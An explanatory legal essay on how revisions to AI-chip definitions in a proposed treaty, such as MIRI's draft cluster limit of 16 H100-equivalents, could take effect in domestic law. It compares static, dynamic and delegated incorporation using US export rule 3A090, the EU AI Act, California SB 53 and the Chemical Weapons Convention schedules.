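# How changing treaty definitions of AI hardware could take effect in domestic law without new legislation

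## AI chip definitions in a proposed treaty, and how they would change

A treaty on AI hardware would commit states to limit or monitor the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. No such treaty exists. By late November 2026, the United States and China had announced no limit on chips. They had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a communication channel for serious incidents, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

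Researchers have drafted treaties on AI chips, and any such treaty has to define which chips its duties apply to. That definition becomes outdated quickly because chips get faster and better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Drafters therefore have good reason to let a technical body revise the definition after the treaty takes effect. By then, member countries will have passed laws based on the old definition. The difficulty is how to treat a company that only the new definition covers when its legislature has not voted again.

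A treaty binds states, which usually sign the text first and take on its duties later by ratification, their formal act of consent. In the United States, the President ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present have voted in favour. Technical detail often sits in an annex, an attachment that the parties can often amend by a quicker procedure than the main text. A treaty does not normally put duties on companies by itself. In many countries, the legislature must first pass an implementing statute, which gives the treaty's duties force at home, and an agency then fills in the detail by regulation, a binding rule that it makes under a power in the statute. The exception is a self-executing treaty, which courts apply as domestic law without an implementing statute. The United States used an implementing statute for the Chemical Weapons Convention. After ratification, Congress passed the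 act in 1998 and the Department of Commerce wrote regulations. Whether a change to a treaty's definition takes effect at home without new legislation then depends largely on whether the statute copied the definition as it stood on one date or refers to the treaty as amended from time to time.

### The draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the full text of a draft agreement in November 2025. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede in the 2026 conference version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that the political will for it does not yet exist. The draft is useful even to readers who do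 not share their alarm, because it contains specific numbers and a procedure for changing them, so a lawyer can examine what each change would do.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and requires monitoring of runs above 10²². Enforcing these limits requires knowing where the chips are, so Article V obliges each party to ensure that every "covered chip cluster" within its jurisdiction is in a facility that the party has declared to an international technical body, and that the chips there are open to monitoring. This duty falls on the state, and the article neither specifies how the state should make private owners comply nor instructs it to pass a statute. The earlier online version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, does include such an instruction in its article on AI research, which requires parties to enact or amend statutes so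 that they can punish forbidden work.

### What the definition counts

The proposed treaty defines covered hardware in several layers, the lowest of which is the AI chip. It defines an AI chip as an integrated circuit designed primarily for AI computation. The term may also include hardware built for other purposes that an owner could repurpose, and more precise wording is left to an annex that has not been written. According to the proposal, no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so coverage depends mostly on a measure of capacity.

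That measure is the H100-equivalent: the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 SXM, a data-centre chip that performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The draft also expresses it in Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure from US export rules, which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of those operations. The formula is TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The 2 appears because each such step counts as two operations. For a single H100 the sum is

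990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP,

and for sixteen of them

15,840 × 16 = 253,440 TPP.

Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter numbers. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but it scores 15,840 either way. The earlier draft also gives 15,840 as the combined speed of sixteen H100s, in trillions of operations per second, because the number of chips happens to equal the bit length. The November text uses 989 instead of 990, which gives 15,824 and 253,184, about 0.1% lower.

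A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips, or networked cluster of them, with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work on the same tasks. The proposal's examples of covered clusters include every supercomputer, as well as a set of three eight-chip H100 servers in one building.

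### Why sixteen, and why it may not stay there

The treaty's drafters chose the limit of 16 as a compromise between safety and what inspectors can find. Sixteen H100s, running on 8-bit numbers at half their theoretical speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, which is forbidden. An owner of undeclared chips could therefore do small training runs but would find a large one impractical. The limit also spares nearly all private individuals, since sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. A lower limit would catch more clusters, but small ones are hard to find. The drafters think that data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

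They acknowledge that the limit may nevertheless have to be lowered, for example to 8 H100-equivalents. A footnote to *Article II* of the earlier version describes 16 as twice the "clearly-safe" limit in the book that the draft accompanied, so the book's limit was 8.

The paper cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and concludes that the size of cluster worth monitoring would fall at the same rate. To give the same protection, a limit of 16 would then have to fall to 8 in under eight months and to about 5 after a year. The draft also restricts the research that drives this progress, in the hope of a much slower decline. But some of that research may continue despite the restriction, and the paper describes its numbers as guesses that need further study. A country that needed new legislation for each reduction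 could easily fall behind.

### Number, unit and category

Lowering the threshold from 16 to 8 changes only the number. This is the easiest kind of change for owners to follow, because they already know what to count and just have to compare their total with the new figure.

A change in the unit of a limit is harder to notice than a change in the number. The limit is "16" in both versions of the proposed treaty, but the earlier version measured only computing capacity, and the November version added memory as an alternative test. A chip as fast as an H100 might have twice the memory, 160 gigabytes. Under the earlier version, an owner could hold sixteen of these chips and stay outside the definition. Under the November version, nine would bring the owner inside it, because together they hold 1,440 gigabytes, more than sixteen H100s do.

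A change of category alters which kinds of hardware the treaty covers. The annex on AI chips, which has not yet been written, could for instance include graphics cards sold for gaming. The authors also foresee that a new approach to AI might need fewer specialised chips than present methods do, in which case the agreement itself would probably need updating. Such changes can affect people who never thought of themselves as owning AI hardware, and they require more judgement than arithmetic. A legislature might hesitate to let an official redefine a category, even if it would let the same official adjust a number.

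### Who may make the change

Article III sets up an Executive Council to govern the agreement and a Coalition Technical Body to do the technical work. The Council's only initial members are the United States and China, and it appoints the Director-General who heads the Technical Body. Under Article XIII, the Technical Body may test models produced by declared training runs, and it uses the results to help judge whether the thresholds still fit.

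Ordinarily, the Technical Body proposes a change to a technical definition through the Director-General, and either of the Council's two members can veto it. The draft is unclear about whether the Council must approve the change or merely not veto it. Article III uses the word "proposes" and requires consensus for the Council's own decisions, which suggests that nothing changes until the Council agrees. Article XIV says the Technical Body can change definitions itself, subject to the veto, and MIRI summarises the procedure the same way. On that second reading, a change could take effect while the Council stayed silent. Because each member holds a veto, the political result will often be the same on both readings, but a domestic court or agency would want to know which event made the new definition law and on what date. The draft also sets no deadline for a veto.

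The urgent procedure is more precise. Applied to the size of a covered cluster, it runs as follows:

1. The Director-General concludes that the limit of 16 is too high and that inaction would pose a security risk.
2. The Director-General lowers the limit immediately, without a vote.
3. The lower limit stays in effect for thirty days.
4. After thirty days it lapses unless the Executive Council has approved it. Either the United States or China can end it by withholding approval.

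It is unclear from the treaty's text whether a member could use its general veto to cancel the change before the thirty days are up. No rule stops the Director-General from issuing the same change again after it lapses. Whether such a temporary change could bind a citizen depends on domestic law.

The urgent power covers "the size of covered compute clusters", training thresholds and the boundaries of restricted research. Changing the number that sets a cluster's size clearly falls within that wording. Adding a new unit or category of chip would seem to need the ordinary procedure, although someone could argue that adding a memory test also alters the "size" of a cluster. Any fundamental revision to the purposes of an article requires a formal amendment, which again takes effect by consensus of the Council. The proposal does not specify where a technical definition stops and a fundamental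 revision begins, and a sufficiently broad redefinition of "AI chip" could be either.

Other parties have no vote or veto at any of these stages, so a government such as Canada's or Japan's would have to apply definitions it could not block. The Council may invite selected countries to take part in its debates, and any party may recommend an amendment, but the Council can ignore it. A party that objects to a lower limit can withdraw on twelve months' notice, but during that year it must give up its covered clusters or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power by arguing that an agreement adapts fastest when few parties have to consent to a change. They expect the Council may later admit other states with particular leverage over AI.

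The earlier online version distributes this power differently. Its Article III creates a Council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The Director-General has the same thirty-day power. When a change comes before the Council, members first seek consensus, and if they have not reached it after 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. A full conference of the parties adopts and revises annexes on the Council's recommendation. Every party must accept an amendment to the main text, though one that the Council recommends also passes if no party rejects it within 90 days.

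The two texts differ greatly for an American company. Under the November text, a lower limit cannot last more than thirty days unless the US government accepts it. Under the earlier text, the United States could vote against a lower limit, lose, and still be obligated to the other parties to apply it.

### Two firms and a missing deadline

Two hypothetical firms illustrate the effect of a change. The first keeps two eight-chip H100 servers in one room. Chips in the same place are counted together, so the firm has exactly 16 H100-equivalents. The definition requires more than 16, so the firm falls outside it, but one more chip would bring it in. The second firm has a single eight-chip server, which counts as 8 H100-equivalents.

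If the limit then drops from 16 to 8, the two-server firm owns a covered chip cluster without having bought or moved anything. The one-server firm stays outside the definition because its total of 8 does not exceed the new limit.

The two-server firm's government would have to ensure that the chips are in a declared facility and register their location, quantity and serial numbers. Any transfer would need fourteen days' notice and the Technical Body's approval, and nobody could destroy the chips without oversight. According to the paper, owners of small clusters may have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

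The draft gives the firm no grace period in which to do this. Article V allows 120 days for locating and consolidating covered clusters, but that period starts when the agreement enters into force, so it would be long over if the limit were lowered in the third year. Nothing in the articles on hardware, governance or revision starts a new period for owners whom a later change brings in. Governments must update their registers at least every 90 days, so the firm's chips would have to appear in the next update, but that is a reporting deadline for the state and gives the owner no extra time. An urgent change makes the gap even more awkward, because the change may lapse after 30 days, a quarter of the time Article V allows for the first round of consolidation.

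If the firm moved one server to another building, each site would hold exactly 8. Neither site would then meet the definition, provided no fast link joined them and they did not share work. Article V forbids the parties to split up chips in order to take them out of coverage, but this ban, like the rest of the article, applies to the parties, which are states. The firm's own country would have to apply the ban to the firm, and give it any time to comply, through domestic law.

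## Fixed, moving and delegated definitions in a statute

Suppose a treaty like MIRI's draft is in force and its technical body lowers the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. The firm with two servers in one room now owns a covered chip cluster under the treaty. Whether it has a duty under its own country's law depends on how the legislature worded the definition in the implementing statute. The statute may leave changes to the definition to the legislature, the treaty body, or a national official.

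### Three ways to word the definition

Under static incorporation, a statute adopts an outside text as it stood on a given date, and later changes to that text have no effect. A model clause would read:

> "Covered chip cluster" has the meaning given in Article II of the Agreement as that article stood on 1 January 2027.

Writing "more than 16 H100-equivalents" into the statute has the same effect. Either way, the two-server firm has no new duty until the legislature votes again, and its country may be in breach of the treaty in the meantime.

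Under dynamic incorporation, a statute adopts an outside text as amended from time to time:

> "Covered chip cluster" has the meaning given in Article II of the Agreement, as amended or revised from time to time.

British lawyers call this an ambulatory reference. The firm's duty begins when the revision takes effect under the treaty, without any action by the national government. American statutes on ozone-depleting chemicals and on pollution from ships contain such references. Larkin, in *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, discusses a broader one in the Lacey Act, which makes it a federal offence to import animals or plants in violation of another country's law. When that country changes its wildlife law, what counts as an American crime changes too. Larkin thinks this is unconstitutional, but prosecutors have used the Act in federal court, so the technique works in practice.

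With a delegated definition, a statute lets an official or agency set or amend the definition within stated limits:

> "Covered chip cluster" means a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents in total, or more than any lower number, not below 4, that the Secretary sets by regulation.

Under this wording, the firm's duty begins when the Secretary's regulation takes effect. The Secretary could decline to follow the treaty body, go to 8 before it did, or go to 5 when it had stopped at 8.

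One way to classify a statutory definition is to suppose that the treaty body changes its own definition and no domestic authority responds. If the firm's duty changes anyway, the statutory definition is dynamic. If the duty stays the same but an official could change it by regulation, the definition is delegated. If only the legislature could change it, the definition is static.

Some clauses can be read as either static or dynamic. For example, a statute might provide that "covered chip cluster" has the meaning given in Article II of the Agreement, without including a date or the words "as amended". A court then has to choose between the two readings.

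Another statute might copy the treaty's list of chips into a schedule and instruct an agency to "conform" the schedule to later changes. The copied list is fixed on the day the statute passes, but the definition is delegated because the agency has the power to update it. If the agency must do so within, say, sixty days, it has almost no choice, and the result is close to dynamic incorporation. But if the agency is late, the old list remains the law, and somebody would have to sue the agency to get the new one. The word "conform" also limits the agency to following the treaty, whereas the Secretary in the model clause could act before the treaty changed. An agency with sixty days to act might never implement a thirty-day emergency change of the kind MIRI's draft allows, because the change could lapse first.

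### How American courts read an undated reference

American courts usually begin with a rule of thumb about how specific the reference is. The standard authority for it is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hassett v. Welch* (1938). A 1926 statute taxed certain gifts as part of a dead person's estate. One subsection listed the taxable gifts, and another applied that list to gifts made before or after the statute passed. In March 1931 Congress added to the list gifts where the giver kept the income for life. The government then tried to tax the estate of a man who had made such a gift in 1924 and died in 1932, arguing that the "before or after" subsection now covered the longer list.

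The Court disagreed. It held that when one provision adopts another by a specific reference, the effect is the same as copying out the words. Later additions are not included unless the legislature expressly intended them to be. The Court turned to this rule only after finding the statute ambiguous, and it had other reasons for its result, including the principle that doubts in a tax law favour the taxpayer. It also acknowledged in a footnote that a New York court had ruled the other way. *Hassett* is therefore good authority for a presumption, but it doesn't reliably predict the outcome of every case.

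Courts presume the opposite about a general reference. A 1945 act gave international organisations the "same immunity" from lawsuits "as is enjoyed by foreign governments". At the time, foreign governments could not be sued in American courts even over their commercial dealings, but they later lost that protection. When people in India sued the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private business, over a power plant it had financed, the corporation claimed the immunity that foreign governments had in 1945. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2019, reasoning that a statute referring to a general subject adopts the law on that subject as it stands when a question arises, while a reference to a particular title or section number adopts the text as it stood at enactment.

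Dissenting in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, Justice Breyer (2019) wrote that a canon of this kind is "at most a rule of thumb" and that courts had read very similar wording both ways. A Missouri court in 1893 read a reference in an election statute as moving with the law, while a New York court in 1944 read one in a municipal statute as fixed. Breyer looked instead to Congress's purpose in 1945, which was to meet American commitments to new bodies such as the United Nations. He read the reference as fixed because he thought a shrinking immunity would defeat that purpose.

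For a chip treaty, Breyer's method would probably give the opposite result and let the definition change with the treaty. Congress would have passed the statute to keep the United States in compliance with an agreement whose definitions are meant to change, and a frozen definition would put the country in breach at the first revision. The canon, however, favours freezing, since "Article II of the Agreement" is about as specific as a reference can be. A reference to "any chips that the Agreement requires the United States to declare" would look more general, so its meaning would be more likely to change with the treaty.

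The government could also argue that the treaty's text on the day of enactment already included the procedure for revising definitions, so a lower limit set under that procedure applies the adopted text instead of amending it. An owner would reply that *Hassett* expressly excludes later "modifications". If the statute carried penalties, many judges would be reluctant to extend it by implication. Congress can easily avoid the dispute by including either a date or the phrase "as amended from time to time", because clear wording overrides both presumptions.

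### Export category 3A090

American export controls provide the best evidence of how a delegated definition of AI hardware works over time. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of goods that need a licence for export to certain destinations, including advanced chips under entry 3A090. Congress authorised the list in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 but set no threshold for chips. It also exempted changes to the list from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relies on both the authorisation and the exemption.

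The bureau created 3A090 in a rule released on 7 October 2022. It was concerned that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to modernise its military (Federal Register, 2022). To be covered by the entry, a chip needed a processing score of at least 4,800, on the same scale as today's TPP, and the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

NVIDIA's A100 chip met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. By November 2022 the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but had a link speed of 400. It later sold them the H800, a version of the H100 whose links were also slowed. Both chips were legal to export without a licence, although the H800's processing score was more than three times the bureau's limit.

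The bureau closed this gap a year later. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that the new rule dropped link speed, the very parameter around which NVIDIA had designed its chips for China. In its place the bureau used TPP and a new measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. (Only silicon made with advanced processes counts towards the area.) Since 17 November 2023, a chip has fallen under paragraph a of the entry if it has either

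- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

Paragraph b covers a range of weaker chips. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, reported that these chips have either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Density matters because a buyer can combine several small chips. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 and an area of 250 square millimetres has a density of 6.4, so paragraph a covers it even though its TPP is a third of 4,800. A chip with the same TPP and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.0, and neither paragraph covers it.

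| NVIDIA chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Met the 2022 thresholds? | Met the 2023 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

NVIDIA designed the H20 in response to the 2023 rule. Its TPP is 32 points below the lower limit of 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is just under the 3.2 that would have brought it into paragraph b. It also has fast memory, which is valuable for running AI models after training but was not measured by either threshold. In April 2025 NVIDIA disclosed that the government had sent it an individual notice requiring a licence to export the H20, or any other chip matching its memory or link bandwidth, to China. The notice thus applied a memory-based test to one company without changing the published thresholds.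 That summer the government reversed its position and agreed to grant licences.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) responds to 43 public comments on the 2022 rule. Some commenters wanted to be consulted before such rules were issued, and one asked for longer delays before they took effect. The bureau agreed that delays reduce confusion, but said a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts. A treaty body lowering a cluster limit would face the same conflict. The two-server firm would need time to register its chips, but an owner who wanted to hide chips could use that time to do so.

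The entry also came to cover different kinds of goods. According to CSET, the 2023 criteria added powerful gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips, well beyond those needed to train the most advanced models. In December 2024 the bureau added a paragraph c for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. A statute from early 2024 that covered "items in 3A090, as amended" would then have begun to cover memory chips, whether or not any legislator had considered them.

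### The rules of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration, the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips with different tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until its formal repeal in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says it was uncertain in the interim which parts of the rule were still valid. A statute that referred to the export regulations "as amended" would have been subject to the same uncertainty for those eighteen months, because the regulations still contained a rule that the government was not enforcing.

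The bureau also published a rule on 16 January 2025 to make chip manufacturers check their customers. The rule presumed that certain advanced chips belong in paragraph a unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. This changed how much evidence a company needed to stay outside the definition without changing the definition's numbers. Four weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the text of 3A090. A statute that automatically followed the entry would have applied the uncorrected text until then.

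The next major change loosened the controls. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that NVIDIA could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The rule implementing the policy took effect 38 days later, on 15 January 2026. Applications to export chips to China had faced a presumption of denial, but the bureau now considers them case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter meets several conditions. One condition limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.

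The January rule improved the chance of getting a licence to export an H200, but it did not amend 3A090. The H200 was still a listed chip and still needed a licence. Anyone drafting a statute that borrows from the export regulations has to choose between the list and the licensing policy, because the upper limit in the policy is more than four times the 4,800 in the list.

The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after the bureau released it for public inspection. It tightens the controls again, this time by counting chips in groups. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.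 That is about the computing power of 758 H100s, or 47 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Morrison Foerster notes that several data centres count as one if their operators have networked them to work as a whole.

The rule gives data centres already supplying such customers 90 days to obtain a licence. MIRI's draft has no such grace period. The rule also adds a licence requirement for exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and lets the Secretary of Commerce designate more countries after consulting other officials. To follow an executive order, it replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so a statute that identified chips by a label such as "advanced AI items" would no longer match the regulations word for word.

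### Numbers and pointers in the chip bills

Members of Congress have responded to these swings with bills of their own. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. These were the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his endorsement as the last approval the package needed before lawmakers could include it in the defence bill. As of 5 December the package had not become law.

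The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. As introduced in May 2025, it covers chips and computers classified on the export list under 3A090 and several related entries, or under any successor or substantially similar entry. This is a dynamic reference to a delegated definition, since the bureau would decide what the statute covers by editing its own list. However, the bill has no "as amended" clause, and an entry number is a specific reference of the kind that would be frozen under *Hassett*. The mention of successor entries suggests that Congress wants the definition to move. It would be odd to follow the list when the bureau renumbers an entry but not when it changes a threshold, though a company with a chip just above a new threshold could still argue that the old one applies.

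The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before exporting to countries of concern. The version senators first proposed in 2025 also included a policy of denying licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Congress left the bill out of the defence act it passed that December, and a month later the bureau made it possible to license chips with more than four times that TPP. If Congress had enacted a binding ban at 4,800, the administration would have needed a new law to approve the H200.

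The AI Overwatch Act has a similar purpose. Faisal reports that it would bar sales of Blackwell-calibre chips, the NVIDIA generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Setting a period is sensible for a product that ages quickly, because legislators can take the decision from the executive for a while without assuming that a limit chosen in 2026 will still make sense in 2030.

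### Thresholds in the European Union and California

Legislators in the EU and California have dealt with the same problem for AI models. Their thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train a model, not on hardware capacity.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, the Act presumes it for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. Exceeding the fixed threshold therefore triggers scrutiny, while the capability required by the underlying test rises automatically as the best models improve.

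The definition is delegated because the Commission can amend the number by a delegated act, which changes limited parts of an EU law without the full legislative process. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as grounds for doing so. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new number becomes law and could take effect within about half a year of the Commission's decision. They can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes.

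California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a fixed threshold. In force since January 2026, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must report every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, on whether the definitions need updating. It can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The annual report at least raises the question with legislators before the number is badly outdated. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

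### How quickly a fixed number ages, and what it protects

Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model of August 2024 with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations in August 2026, far below the European threshold. If their assumption is even roughly right, a fixed threshold meant to capture a particular level of danger loses most of its value within two years.

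The export rules went out of date even faster because they were precise enough for NVIDIA to design around. Within about a month, before algorithms or manufacturing had changed much, the company had a chip on the market just outside the 2022 definition. A treaty limit of 16 H100-equivalents would invite owners to respond the same way, by building clusters of exactly 16.

Delegation may not solve the problem. The bureau needed no vote and no advance consultation, yet it took thirteen months to make its published thresholds cover the A800 and H800, and about as long again to act against the H20. It then changed its policy on the H200 within six weeks of the President's decision. Legal procedure had little to do with the difference in speed. An agency that can act in days may still wait a year because it has not noticed the gap, has not agreed on a remedy, or does not want one. The real disadvantage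 of a fixed number is that a legislature would add its own delay on top of such a wait.

In return, owners get certainty. The two-server firm can read the statute, count its chips and know whether the law applies to it until the legislature publicly changes the definition. NVIDIA lacked that certainty with the H20, which was outside the published definition but became subject to a licence requirement through a private notice. Voters also get a recorded vote. No member of Congress had to vote on adding gaming chips and memory to 3A090, or on allowing the H200 to go to China.

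Opponents of moving definitions mostly fear quiet expansion, and the history of 3A090 includes good examples. But the January 2026 rule was a quiet relaxation, and it alarmed those who wanted tighter limits. Supporters of a chip treaty therefore also have a reason to want some numbers in the statute. If an official may lower the limit from 16 but never raise it, as in the model clause above, an administration that loses interest in the treaty cannot weaken the definition without the legislature's approval.

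## How chemical weapons schedules and nuclear export lists are updated in national law

One government wrote export entry 3A090 and could revise it alone. Under a treaty, an international body changes the list first, and each government must then put the change into effect domestically. Governments have done this for decades with chemicals and nuclear equipment, in two ways. A change to the lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention binds every member state from a fixed date. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, changes its lists, companies don't have to comply until a government writes the change into law.

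### The simplified procedure for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers it. The Convention's Annex on Chemicals has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals subject to declaration and inspection. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous, such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no civilian use. The chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3 have more industrial uses, so the controls on them are lighter.

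Amending the main text is difficult. A majority of all parties must vote in favour at a special conference, none may vote against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the result. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* provides a simpler procedure for the Annex on Chemicals:

1. Any party may send a proposal to the Director-General of the OPCW, who circulates it.
2. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate its consequences.
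3. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend adoption or rejection.
4. The parties then have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands.
5. A single objection sends the proposal to the next session of the Conference, where all the parties meet.
6. The Director-General notifies the parties of an approved change. It takes effect for all of them 180 days later, unless the Council recommends or the Conference sets a different period.

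Silence also commonly counts as agreement in shipping treaties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if an objection sends a proposed change to the Conference, members first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. One state can therefore delay a change but not veto it, and a state that loses the vote gets no exemption. After the Conference approved changes in 2019, the Director-General confirmed that no state had to deposit an instrument of ratification or acceptance (OPCW, 2019).

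Every change to the Annex on Chemicals, however large, goes through this procedure. That avoids the uncertainty in MIRI's draft about which changes need a formal amendment. But even without an objection, the stages can take 360 days (90 + 90 + 180), which is long enough for a chip limit to lose most of its value at the rate of progress MIRI assumes.

### The Novichok listing

The schedules stayed the same for more than twenty years. Then, on 4 March 2018, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, and was not on any of the schedules. In June, a second exposure in nearby Amesbury killed a woman.

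*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes the diplomacy that followed. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed adding two new families of chemicals to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018. The Executive Council recommended the proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019, exactly 90 days later. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. In February, the Council rejected Russia's own five-part proposal, largely because the OPCW's staff had found that one part did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

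On 9 April, a few days before the deadline for objections, Russia objected to the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the Council's decision to reject Russia's package. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference. Russia dropped the disputed part of its package, and the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The Director-General notified the parties on 10 December, so the changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

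The process took 600 days. Without the objections, the joint proposal would probably have taken effect around October 2019, about eight months earlier. In return for the delay, Russia joined the consensus on a listing that had begun with an accusation against it, and the schedules gained other nerve agents from Russia's proposal.

The two sides also disagreed about how broadly to define the new entries. Kelle estimates that the families in the joint proposal cover about 300 billion possible molecules, not counting some variants. The matching entries in Russia's proposal covered seven molecules. Russia complained that the broad families might include substances with relatively low toxicity. Negotiators of a treaty on chips would face the same choice between listing known products and using a formula that also covers products nobody has made yet.

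Even a very broad formula can miss a dangerous chemical. In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with another Novichok agent. Its structure combined features of several listed chemicals, but it was not on any schedule.

### What the American statutes copy

Congress used two techniques in the act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. One was static incorporation, in which three paragraphs of 22 U.S.C. § 6701 copy the Convention's original schedules into the statute. Congress has not updated the statutory list of Schedule 1 chemical agents, which has twelve entries, including sarin, mustard gas and ricin, but no Novichok.

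Other paragraphs of the same section refer to the treaty, providing that the toxic chemicals and precursors (ingredients) identified for verification "are listed in schedules contained in the Annex on Chemicals". They don't include a date or the words "as amended". A Novichok is therefore outside the statute's definition of a Schedule 1 chemical agent, but it may be one of the listed toxic chemicals to which these other paragraphs refer.

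The criminal law on chemical weapons has its own definitions, in section 229F of title 18. That section also refers to the Annex rather than copying the schedules, as Justia's *1999 US Code* (1999) shows. Congress has amended it only once, in 2006, to correct a cross-reference about ships, according to Counsel Stack's *Definitions*. Its definition of a chemical weapon does not depend on the schedules.

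In practice, companies look to a third list, the copy of the schedules in the Commerce Department's regulations, which the department updated for the Novichoks. The act authorises the President to choose the agencies that will "issue, amend, or revise" such regulations to carry out both the statute and the Convention. The American definition therefore relies mostly on delegation, although the statute also contains a fixed list and several undated references.

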